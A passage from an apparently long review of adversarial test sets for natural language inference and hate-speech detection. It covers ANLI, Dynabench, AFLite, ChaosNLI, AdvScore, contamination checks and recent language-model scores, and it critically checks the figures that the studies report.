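Checking the labels added one or two points on each test, so correct labels seem to matter when the rest of the method stays the same. The gain on MNLI was large even though the new examples were all based on SNLI's photo captions.

The ANLI scores are hard to reconcile with other results. The small model, trained only on SNLI, starts at 75%, but a larger RoBERTa trained on both SNLI and MNLI scored between 22% and 48% on the three rounds, and *VAULT* reports 57.9% for a far larger T5 model. The test items or labels may have differed from the usual ones. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the six-point gain is weak evidence of robustness to human attacks.

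Since the writer and the judges are much stronger than RoBERTa, some of the improvement probably comes from their knowledge of the task. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better classifier. But requiring the judges to agree unanimously also removes any example that one of them gets wrong, which may include some of the hardest correctly labeled examples.

### Learning which failures to train on

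Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, added a selection step to the same pipeline. They group the checked failures into clusters of similar examples, which might correspond to errors with negation or numbers. A small network then decides which clusters to use for training, based on features such as a cluster's size, how badly the model does on it and how useful similar clusters have been. This is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries different options and learns from the rewards which to choose in which situation. The reward after each retraining is

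$$G = \Delta_{\text{robust}} - \beta_f\,\Delta_{\text{forget}} - \beta_c\,\Delta_{\text{cost}}$$

where the three terms are the improvement on a set of hard validation examples, the loss on ordinary ones and the share of the data budget used. The weights $\beta_f$ and $\beta_c$ set how much forgetting and cost count.

The reported scores are 92.60% on SNLI, 80.95% on ANLI and 71.99% on MNLI. These and all the other results in the main NLI table are identical to *VAULT*'s, so the table gives no evidence that the bandit improves on the simpler method.

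Kazoom and colleagues report that choosing clusters at random gives 89.7% on SNLI, and choosing those with the highest loss gives 91.0%. These comparisons do not favour the bandit, because *VAULT* had already reached 92.6% without it. The bandit system and *VAULT* also have identical scores without the label check, although they are supposed to select examples differently.

The new results are on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, where a large RoBERTa model labelled 82.5% of the test claims correctly and the best earlier system in the comparison labelled 80.2% correctly. The systems differ in more than their training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the bandit.

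*VAULT* and the bandit method were tested on existing datasets rather than against new human attacks, as was the 2026 hate-speech work by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team had eight language models write hateful and harmless text about 34 groups, then trained detectors on a balanced selection of 67,000 examples. Over four outside datasets, the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 70.7 to 78.4. The RoBERTa model from the English adversarial project rose from 75.2 to 78.1, so machine-written data still helped after four rounds of human attacks.

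## Dynabench and the dispute over whether adversarial tests are fair

ANLI's test sets are fixed, so every later model is tested on examples that people wrote to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Kiela and colleagues proposed an alternative to fixed benchmarks, in which people keep writing examples to fool whichever model is best at the time. They built the website Dynabench for this purpose, and Vidgen and colleagues used it to collect their hate-speech entries. Other researchers objected that a test made of one model's errors treats models unequally and may not measure the intended ability.

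### A benchmark that keeps changing

Dynabench opened with four tasks: NLI, hate speech, question answering and sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral). Volunteers could attack a model on the website, and researchers could send paid crowd workers there. The attacks worked much as in ANLI, but the site could also highlight the words that had most affected the model's answer. The first three NLI rounds came from ANLI, and a fourth targeted two models with different architectures.

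Fixed benchmarks needed replacing, the argument went, partly because models catch up with human performance on them too quickly. Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that this is a problem, though they reject Dynabench's solution in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, had to exclude most of the tasks gathered for it in 2019 because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of crowd workers. By 2021, models had also caught up on the remaining eight.

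Kiela and colleagues also argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure for a model in a critical system, where the worst cases matter most. They wanted to judge a model by how often people can fool it. That rate also depends on who is trying, and the researchers expected expert linguists to fool a model much more often than crowd workers would.

### An error rate that doesn't add up

For NLI, Kiela and colleagues report a validated error rate of 33.24% over 170,294 examples. The rates in ANLI's three rounds were 18.33%, 8.07% and 8.60%, which average about 9.5% when weighted by the number of examples. The Dynabench rate is more than three times as high, but that alone does not show that models had become easier to fool.

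They had not, because the examples are nearly the same. ANLI contains 169,265 of the 170,294 examples, so the fourth round had only about 1,000 at that point. Even if all of those had fooled the model, the overall rate would be about 10%. A rate of 33.24% would require about 56,600 confirmed errors, and ANLI had about 16,100.

Kiela and colleagues say that they divided confirmed errors by total examples, but they must have counted some other way. A plain average of the four rounds' error rates would reach 33.24% only if about 98% of the fourth round's examples were confirmed errors. They also write that crowd workers succeeded less than one time in ten in ANLI's later rounds, which agrees with the original figures.

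### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues accept that people trying to fool a model may write sentences that nobody would otherwise write, and they recommend testing on natural text as well. In their sentiment project, workers who edited sentences from real reviews produced more varied sentences than those who started from scratch. The hate-speech annotators adapted real posts for a similar reason, though this brought no clear gain on Reddit posts.

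The examples also depend on the target model. To reduce this dependence, Dynabench used several target models with different architectures. This can't account for models that nobody has built yet, a criticism Kiela and colleagues call "very valid". They assume that the examples a group of good models gets wrong are roughly those that will be difficult for future models.

Annotators might also focus on a model's newest weakness while the model loses its ability to handle older attacks. The answer is to test every model on all earlier rounds, perhaps giving the oldest less weight.

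Scores are also hard to compare when the test keeps changing. Kiela and colleagues point to WMT, an annual machine-translation contest with new test data each time, where researchers accept that a score from 2014 is not comparable with one from 2016. The analogy works for changes in difficulty. But WMT's organisers don't pick sentences because one particular contestant mistranslated them, so the analogy doesn't address the objection about target models.

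Adversarial examples also cost more. The datasets' creators report that an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. Kiela and colleagues describe the extra expense as a bet that each example is worth more to researchers, and suggest that the benchmarks may stay useful longer.

### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl think collecting a model's errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. They mainly worry that a new model can do well either by making fewer errors than the original model or just by making different ones.

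A test built from one model's errors can rank a more accurate model below a less accurate one. Suppose the target model gets 100 of 1,000 ordinary items wrong, and those 100 become the test. Model A also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong but shares only 10 of those errors with the target, so it scores 90% on the test. Model B makes half as many errors as model A, but the target made all 50 of them too, so model B scores only 50%.

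Researchers could exploit this, for instance by pretraining a model only on text that the target never saw. Keeping only the items that the target gets wrong can also remove whole skills from a test. If the target handles negation well, few items about negation will remain, and a later model that handles it badly will lose few points.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve ordinary tests. They want reliable labels, items that cover the full range of the task, enough items to tell good models apart, and some penalty for socially biased models. They don't believe any benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four conditions in 2021.

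Their alternative is also expensive. They estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, or more than $2 per example. They want tests this large because differences between very good models are small. They say that detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. If the two scores are independent, the factor is nearer 12, because scores close to 100% also vary less by chance.

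They do accept adversarial competitions, in which people attack each of several models and the organisers compare how hard each one is to fool. Because each model is attacked directly, none benefits from having different weaknesses than a shared target. The question-answering experiment worked this way, with workers randomly assigned to write new attacks on one of four models. Dynabench's error rate is a similar measure, provided that the attackers and their instructions stay the same across models. So the disagreement is mostly about reusing the collected errors to test other models.

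### Other models on ANLI

Phang and colleagues measured how much the choice of target model matters by training a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and testing them on ANLI's development sets. On round 1, about half of the models were at chance and the stronger ones were well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, most were at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large, the target in both rounds, fell clearly below chance.

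Most of the other models did no better than chance on these items. If the workers had found only weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, those models should have answered most of the items correctly. In Nie and colleagues' results, RoBERTa trained on the same two datasets scored 8 points below chance in round 2 and 11 points below in round 3. These gaps show roughly how much more accuracy a model loses when it is the target, and they are small compared with the drop from about 90% on MNLI to chance.

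But the models were all pretrained Transformers, so they may share weaknesses that a very different kind of model would not have. A test on which most models score at chance is also useless for ranking them. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about human attacks, partly because only two of their models had been targeted.

### Filtering an existing test automatically

Phang and colleagues mostly studied a different method, an algorithm called AFLite that removes the easy items from an existing test set without anyone writing new ones. A partly trained model turns each item into a vector, and many simple classifiers learn to predict the labels from these vectors. AFLite discards the items that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process until it finds few more to remove. The researchers ran it with each of 18 models on four datasets, including SNLI and MNLI.

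Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI development set. After AFLite filtered the set using the strongest DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%. The models' ranking depended on which model was used as the filter, especially with strong filters. This is partly noise, because when all the scores lie between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. But there was also a consistent bias, in that nearly every model dropped several places when it was itself the filter, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom.

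Stronger filters also left a larger share of items on which the original annotators had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. These findings may not apply to ANLI, where people wrote new sentences and other people had to confirm the label of every test item.

### A hundred opinions on each label

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) measured how much people disagree about such items. They took 3,113 development items from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original labels agreed, and collected 100 new labels for each. To keep out careless answers, they mixed in items with an obvious answer and blocked workers who got too many of those wrong. The new labels are part of the ChaosNLI dataset.

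The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one of them, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators called this an entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones called it neutral. In another, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral.

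The accuracy of models trained on SNLI and MNLI fell closely in line with human agreement, from about 90% on the items people agreed on most to about 50% on those they agreed on least. On the latter, the models did hardly better than a program that always gives the most common label.

The 1,599 MNLI items make up 16% of the MNLI development set but account for roughly half of the errors on it. By the original labels, RoBERTa-large got 67.4% of these items right and about 520 wrong, and a model that scores 90% on the whole set of about 10,000 items would make about 1,000 errors. Any method that picks out a model's errors from an existing test, as AFLite did, will therefore pick out many disputed items.

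ChaosNLI doesn't include ANLI, which had some protection from its checkers. If a share $p$ of people would choose the writer's label, the chance that two of up to three checkers agree with the writer is

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,p = p^2(3 - 2p).$$

An item has a 97% chance of passing the checks when nine in ten people agree with its writer, and a 50% chance when people are evenly divided, so the checks can't have kept out every ambiguous item. Clear mistakes seem to be rare, though, since the linguist who later annotated the development sets seldom disagreed with the labels.

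Nie, Zhou and Bansal suggest asking models to predict how people's answers divide, instead of only which answer is most common. They compared each model's probabilities $\mathbf{q}$ with the shares of human labels $\mathbf{p}$ using the Jensen–Shannon distance,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{q}) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{m}) + \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{q}\,\|\,\mathbf{m})\big)}, \qquad \mathbf{m} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{q})$$

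where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The distance is 0 for a perfect match. On the MNLI items, every model was between 0.31 and 0.32 away from the human answers. A program that gives each label the same probability gets 0.30, and a second group of 100 people came within 0.07. None of the models had trained for this, so the result is no great surprise, but it does mean that their confidence said little about how divided people were. Researchers still use ChaosNLI to study ambiguous labels, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

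### Hard for models and easy for people

An adversarial item should be one that people can answer and models can't. Accuracy shows only half of this. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore that includes both halves. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that person or model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

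$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\gamma_j(\beta_i - \theta_j)\big)$$

where $\beta_i$ is skill, $\theta_j$ is difficulty and $\gamma_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and equal skill and difficulty give 50%. The score of a question is then

$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1 + \delta_j}\,(1 + \kappa_j).$$

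Here $\mu_j$ is the human lead, which is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means above average for one's own group. A larger $\delta_j$ means that the best human players differ more in their chances of answering correctly, which may indicate a badly worded question. The last term, $\kappa_j$, lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for questions that better separate levels of skill.

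Sung and colleagues compared four datasets, using answers from people and ten models.

| Dataset | Task | Human lead | Disagreement | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia questions | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | Fact-checking | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

People beat the models on only two of the four datasets. AdvQA's first place is not independent evidence of its quality, because the same team built it and gave prizes to the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. The penalty for disagreement is also weak. It divides even Bamboogle's score by only 1.11, so a question that people answered much better than models would still score well if the best players disagreed about it.

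People's lead over models partly reflects what the people tested happen to know. On a Bamboogle question about who directed the highest-grossing film, one person answered "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. Such knowledge should matter less in NLI, where the premise supplies much of the information. But Sung and colleagues did not test ANLI, and doing so would require many people to answer its items without seeing the labels.

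### Changes that nobody designed to fool a model

Choosing test examples because a model got them wrong lowers its score by design, so the apparent brittleness might only reflect that selection. HANS and HateCheck are evidence against this, because nobody chose their items for having fooled a particular model, and models still did badly on many of them.

Both tests target suspected weaknesses, though. In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) tried to make a less adversarial test that leaves the usual shortcuts in place. They took items from SNLI and MNLI and replaced a noun, verb or adjective that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis. If "girl" becomes "woman" in both, for example, the label should stay the same. Language models proposed the new words, and a filter kept only those at least as likely in context as the original. In a final check of 100 variants per dataset,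 between 91% and 100% were fluent and kept their label. A model given only the hypothesis still scored 57% on the SNLI variants and 51% on the MNLI ones, so plenty of shortcuts remained.

Models labelled the variants about as accurately as the originals. Zgreabăn and colleagues then set a stricter standard, counting an original as solved only if the model labelled a minimum share of its variants correctly. With the minimum set at about half, most models matched their accuracy on the originals, but at 60% or more, the scores fell below that accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models generalise poorly.

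That conclusion goes further than the halfway point can support. Let $q$ be the share of an original's variants that a model gets right. The score at a threshold $t$ is the proportion of originals with $q \ge t$, and averaging it over all thresholds gives back the ordinary accuracy on variants:

$$\int_0^1 \Pr(q \ge t)\,dt = \mathbb{E}[q].$$

This accuracy is close to the accuracy on the originals. The score must therefore be above that level at low thresholds and below it at high ones, unless the model gets all or none of the variants right for each original.

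Suppose a model gets every variant right for 85% of the originals and every variant wrong for 10%, and the share it gets right is spread evenly between none and all for the other 5%. Its accuracy on variants is 87.5%. The strict score crosses 87.5% at a threshold of one half, although the model is almost perfectly consistent and still scores 85% when it has to get every variant right. A crossing near one half is therefore very weak evidence of how inconsistent a model is.

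In *MERGE*, when a model had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled 97% of the variants correctly. The remaining 3% are real failures, since the changes should not affect the label, but this drop is far smaller than the one on HANS or ANLI. HANS and HateCheck show that brittleness is not just a selection effect. *MERGE* suggests that new words alone cause little of it, and that the large drops come when familiar cues point to the wrong answer.

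### Do adversarial tests last longer?

Writing a benchmark adversarially evidently doesn't guarantee that it will stay useful for longer, a benefit that could justify its cost. Sung and colleagues recalculated their scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, using the models available that year. TrickMe was the most adversarial dataset in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. From 2022 on, FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores, meaning the models did better than the people.

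Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found that 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks were highly saturated, meaning that the best five models had nearly the same score. Saturation affected 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

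Akhtar and colleagues write that expert-driven and adversarial design may delay saturation. They did not record whether people had written each benchmark adversarially, so their study can't test the claim about adversarial design. ANLI is one of the 60 benchmarks in the study, but they don't give its scores.

Their definition of saturation is also a loose one. The index is

$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

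where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and SE is the standard error of the difference. To keep the size of the test set from dominating the result, they calculate SE as if the test had only $\sqrt{n}$ items instead of $n$. ANLI's 3,200 test items would count as about 57. If the best five models scored around 75%, ANLI would be "highly saturated" whenever they were within about five points of each other. With 3,200 items, a gap of five points is more than four ordinary standard errors, so the test could still tell those models apart.

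Akhtar and colleagues mention Dynabench as an example of a benchmark that resists saturation because its data keeps changing, but it is not among the 60 benchmarks they measured. They took most of those from the reports that AI companies publish about new models. The 60 do include ANLI's three fixed rounds. Meta continued to support adversarial data collection for a time through a Dynabench grant, which helped pay for AdvScore and its trivia competition.

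## Large language models on the same tests

The fine-tuned models in the earlier experiments learned one task from thousands of labelled examples, and also learned the shortcuts in those examples. A large language model can do the same task from a description in its prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. Because it doesn't need training on a particular NLI or hate-speech dataset, it may rely less on that dataset's shortcuts. However, its pretraining data may include the test items.

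### ANLI from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to chance on ANLI in 2020, and its developers concluded that NLI was hard for general-purpose models. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) write in *Lost in Inference* that developers then stopped reporting NLI scores when they released large language models. To find out whether the old tests were still useful, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues ran six models on five of them. The models were three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest with 405 billion parameters, and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

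Without examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on SNLI, MNLI, HANS and ANLI. A single solved example helped a great deal, but using more than three or four added little. On the development set of ANLI's third round, the larger models scored far above a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. On some of the other tests, the best models reached 80% to 90%.

Madaan and colleagues also pretrained two models to see when during training the ability appears. The 70-billion-parameter model overtook the fine-tuned BERT on ANLI after about 500 billion tokens. Its only NLI instruction was four solved examples in the prompt.

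### Scores in 2026

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight newer language models on MNLI and ANLI, along with fine-tuned models for comparison. The prompt asked for a one-word answer and gave no examples. The language models had to answer without reasoning first, except xAI's Grok 4.7, which always reasons first and which they ran on only 400 items per task. The ANLI column is the average over the three rounds' test sets. The RoBERTa row combines two models, a small one trained on MNLI and the large one that Nie and colleagues had trained on all their data.

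| Model | MNLI accuracy | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 56.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |

The best of these models score about 20 points higher on ANLI than RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa was trained on some 163,000 ANLI examples. But RoBERTa was at a disadvantage, because workers wrote two of the three rounds to fool models just like it. Size alone doesn't explain the gains, since OLMo 3 7B has about twenty times as many parameters as the large RoBERTa and scored lower.

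The later rounds of ANLI remain harder even for models that its workers never tried to fool. OLMo 3 32B scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after a correction for its preference for certain labels.

Smaller open models do worse on round 3. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. Without examples in the prompt, the models' macro F1 ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. With the best set of examples for each model, scores rose by 2 to 7 points, and Gemma 3 27B had the highest at 66.8.

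These gains are probably a little too high, because Perez and colleagues picked the best of several prompts after seeing the scores. All six scores for prompts without examples are multiples of half a point, which is always true of accuracy on 200 items but would rarely happen with macro F1. If these scores are accuracies on 200 items, each has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

None of these results shows how well current systems can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the models tested in 2026 were not the strongest available, and nearly all of them had to answer without reasoning. The 77.9% is best treated as a lower bound.

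### How well would people do?

A model can't be expected to score 100% on a test with some doubtful labels. The closest thing to a human score for ANLI comes from *NOPE* (2021), a paper about a different NLI dataset. It reports that an individual annotator's label matched the majority label 81.7% of the time on ANLI, compared with 89.0% on SNLI and 88.7% on MNLI.

The 82% figure is only a rough guide. The annotators reached no majority label for 13.0% of the ANLI items, and Nie and colleagues discarded such items, so the figure seems to cover examples that never reached the test sets. People would probably agree more often on the test items. However, counting each annotator's own label towards the majority raises the figure. The linguist who annotated the ANLI development sets disagreed with only 2% to 3% of the official labels, so a careful reader may be able to score well above 82%.

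Many of the errors that strong models make on MNLI come from disputed labels. Madaan and colleagues read 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong, and in every case the correct label was open to interpretation. They also found that larger models' probabilities are closer to the spread of human answers in ChaosNLI, though the answers of two groups of people are still much closer to each other. Nobody seems to have read a strong model's errors on ANLI in the same way, which would show how many of the remaining errors are real mistakes.

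### Removing the nouns

A high score on MNLI could still come from shortcuts. To look for them, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from the test items, as Talman and colleagues had done for BERT and RoBERTa in 2021. For example, "The lawyer never visited the museum" becomes "The never visited the". A person can infer little from what remains, but the word "never" still suggests a contradiction.

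The models start from different scores, so the researchers measured how much of each model's lead over chance was left:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score after the deletion and $c$ the score from guessing. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8% to 72.8%, and guessing gives 33.3%, so

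$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} \approx 72.$$

RoBERTa kept 72% of its lead over chance without seeing a single noun.

Deleting words also makes language models favour one label. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of the MNLI items. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from this shift, and the model may still have information about which items differ. Where a model's scores for each label were available, the researchers corrected for the shift by subtracting each label's average score over the whole test before picking the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its lead on MNLI with this correction and would have kept only 22% without it.

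| Model | Lead kept on MNLI | Lead kept on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

The models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their lead on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference to the share kept. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, kept nearly equal shares on MNLI, even though the larger one scored 10 points higher on ANLI. Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast between the two datasets.

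Grok 4.7 was the exception, with almost equal shares on both. Reasoning may have helped it reconstruct the missing content, but Grok 4.7 was the only reasoning model in the study. Its figures also come from only a few hundred items and were not corrected for favourite answers.

### Have the models seen the answers?

The high scores on damaged MNLI items have two obvious explanations. The models may use shortcuts that survive the damage, or they may have memorised the items during pretraining. MNLI has been online since 2017, so memorisation is quite possible. It would also cast doubt on scores for undamaged items, including those in ANLI.

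Madaan and colleagues checked the undamaged scores using the two models that they had pretrained themselves, because they knew exactly what those models had read. For each test item, they calculated the share of its tokens that belong to a run of eight tokens also found in the pretraining data. They then compared accuracy on the whole test with accuracy on the items whose overlap was at most some threshold $\tau$:

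$$\text{estimated gain}(\tau) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{all items}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{items with overlap} \le \tau).$$

If memorised items had raised the scores, the estimated gain from contamination would be clearly positive. It was close to zero on the four tests other than ANLI. On ANLI it rose sharply at the strictest threshold, but nearly every ANLI item contains at least one matching run of eight tokens, so hardly any items were left for the comparison. The estimate also fluctuated as more items were included. Madaan and colleagues attributed the increase to the very small sample and concluded that contamination had not raised the scores.

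ANLI items match so often because their premises are mostly Wikipedia passages, which are in every large model's training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's public training data for runs of 13 words from premises and hypotheses separately. They found the premises of 72% of round 1 items and 71% of round 2 items, compared with 21% for MNLI. But they found only 1% to 4% of either dataset's longer hypotheses, so there was little sign that the models had been trained on the hypotheses as well.

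If memorization helped models with damaged items, their accuracy should have fallen less on items whose premises were in the training data. Of 80 comparisons testing this across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a clear difference, with some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about four.

These checks can't detect a paraphrased copy of a test item, and nobody outside the companies can run them on GPT-4o or Grok. They also cover only pretraining text, so they would miss labelled examples added in a later stage of training. A developer could have added ANLI's training set this way, since it has been public for years. That would raise a model's score legitimately, but the model would no longer be new to the task.

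### New items in two styles

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 items that could not have been in any model's training data. The premises come from Wikipedia articles and news summaries that people wrote after September 1, 2026. Two language models that were not part of the study wrote most of the hypotheses. They wrote 168 using MNLI's original instructions and examples from MNLI, and 148 using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items pair old and new versions of the same Wikipedia sentence. Volunteers labelled every item, and the researchers kept only those for which the volunteers' labels matched the intended label.

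When the writers imitated MNLI, their hypotheses again contained cues to the correct label. A simple classifier trained only on MNLI hypotheses labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items correctly, compared with 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

Without the nouns, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style items, keeping 50% to 75% of their lead over chance, than on the cue-free items, where they kept 37% to 57%. This is the pattern we should see if shortcuts explained the results on MNLI. Memorisation can't help with either style, so if it were the explanation, the models should have done equally badly on both.

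Then the researchers removed everything except the nouns and verbs, which deletes "not" and "never" but leaves most of the content. The order reversed in all seven models tested this way. They kept 42% to 59% of their lead on the MNLI-style items and 62% to 74% on the cue-free ones. This is hard to explain unless the models relied on shortcuts, because they now did worse on the items that had contained the cues.

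For a single model, some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Without nouns, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 53% on one style and 49% on the other. The reversal is stronger evidence than the agreement between models, which is weaker than agreement between eight separate experiments would be because the models were all tested on the same few hundred items.

On the undamaged items, however, all eight models scored between 98% and 100% when the items were MNLI-style and between 93% and 98% when they were cue-free. The models evidently use shortcuts when they have nothing better, but they lose at most five points when a normal sentence lacks the usual shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between SNLI's easy and hard items on older models, though they defined the groups differently.

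These high scores partly reflect how the researchers built the test. They removed unclear items and used hypotheses written by other language models, which may be easier for language models to judge. They also didn't include items written to fool a model. Scores on ANLI are lower, at 51% to 78%, because people deliberately wrote harder questions and because some of the labels are doubtful.

### Fine-tuning larger models on a few examples

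Fine-tuning can bring back the old pattern in larger models. Stacey and colleagues saw GPT-4o-mini get worse on hard NLI tests after training on 10,000 SNLI pairs. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from two families, Meta's OPT and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, on only 32 to 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI. They tested the models on seven other datasets and removed all neutral items, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy after training on 128 SNLI pairs, averaged over three runs.

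| Model | SNLI | MNLI | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2% | 78.6% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 90.6% | 70.7% | 61.8% | 56.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 80.4% | 61.4% | 57.3% | 52.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 66.7% | 65.4% |

OPT 30B scored 96% on SNLI but barely above chance on ANLI. OLMo 2 32B did better on ANLI, but its 65.4% comes from a two-label version without the neutral items, so it isn't directly comparable with the three-label scores. It is 31% of the way from chance to a perfect score, equivalent to about 54% with three labels. This conversion is rough because the neutral items may have been harder or easier than the rest.

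The models had so few training examples that some of their failures, especially OLMo 2 13B's, may come from not having learned the task. That can't explain the failures of OPT 30B, which did well on both SNLI and MNLI.

Boglioni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether success on one unfamiliar test predicts success on another. Models that do better on their training dataset usually do better elsewhere too, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, the researchers saved many versions of each model during training, predicted each version's score on every unfamiliar test from its score on the training dataset, and kept the prediction errors. They then checked whether a version that beat its predicted score on one unfamiliar test also did so on another.

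Scores on the same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, and larger models were no more consistent. A good ANLI score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of a good HANS score, and vice versa.

### Hate-speech models across datasets

Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for hate speech in *xList-Hate*. They trained older models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on one of three datasets. They then tested each model on that dataset and four others, including HateCheck.

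They also proposed a method that relies less on the training data. A prompted language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether the writer endorses the hateful statement or only quotes it. The model answers each question separately and is never asked whether the post is hateful. A small decision tree, trained on the dataset's labels, uses the ten answers to classify the post as hateful or not.

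Each cell gives the AUC on the dataset the model had trained on, followed by the average over the other four.

| Model | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.89 / 0.75 |
| Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.81 |
| Mistral 24B, checklist | 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.86 |
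| Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, checklist | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.85 |

BERT's and RoBERTa's scores fell by 0.13 to 0.18 on other datasets. Scores with the checklist fell by at most 0.07 and often rose, partly because they had started lower and some of the other datasets are easier. Fine-tuned large language models also usually lost less than BERT and RoBERTa, and Gemma 3 27B did about as well on other datasets with fine-tuning as with the checklist. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the larger model, whether it is fine-tuned or given the checklist. Fine-tuning is less predictable, though. Mistral 24B trained on HateXplain fell to 0.66, below RoBERTa, while the same model with the checklist reached 0.90.

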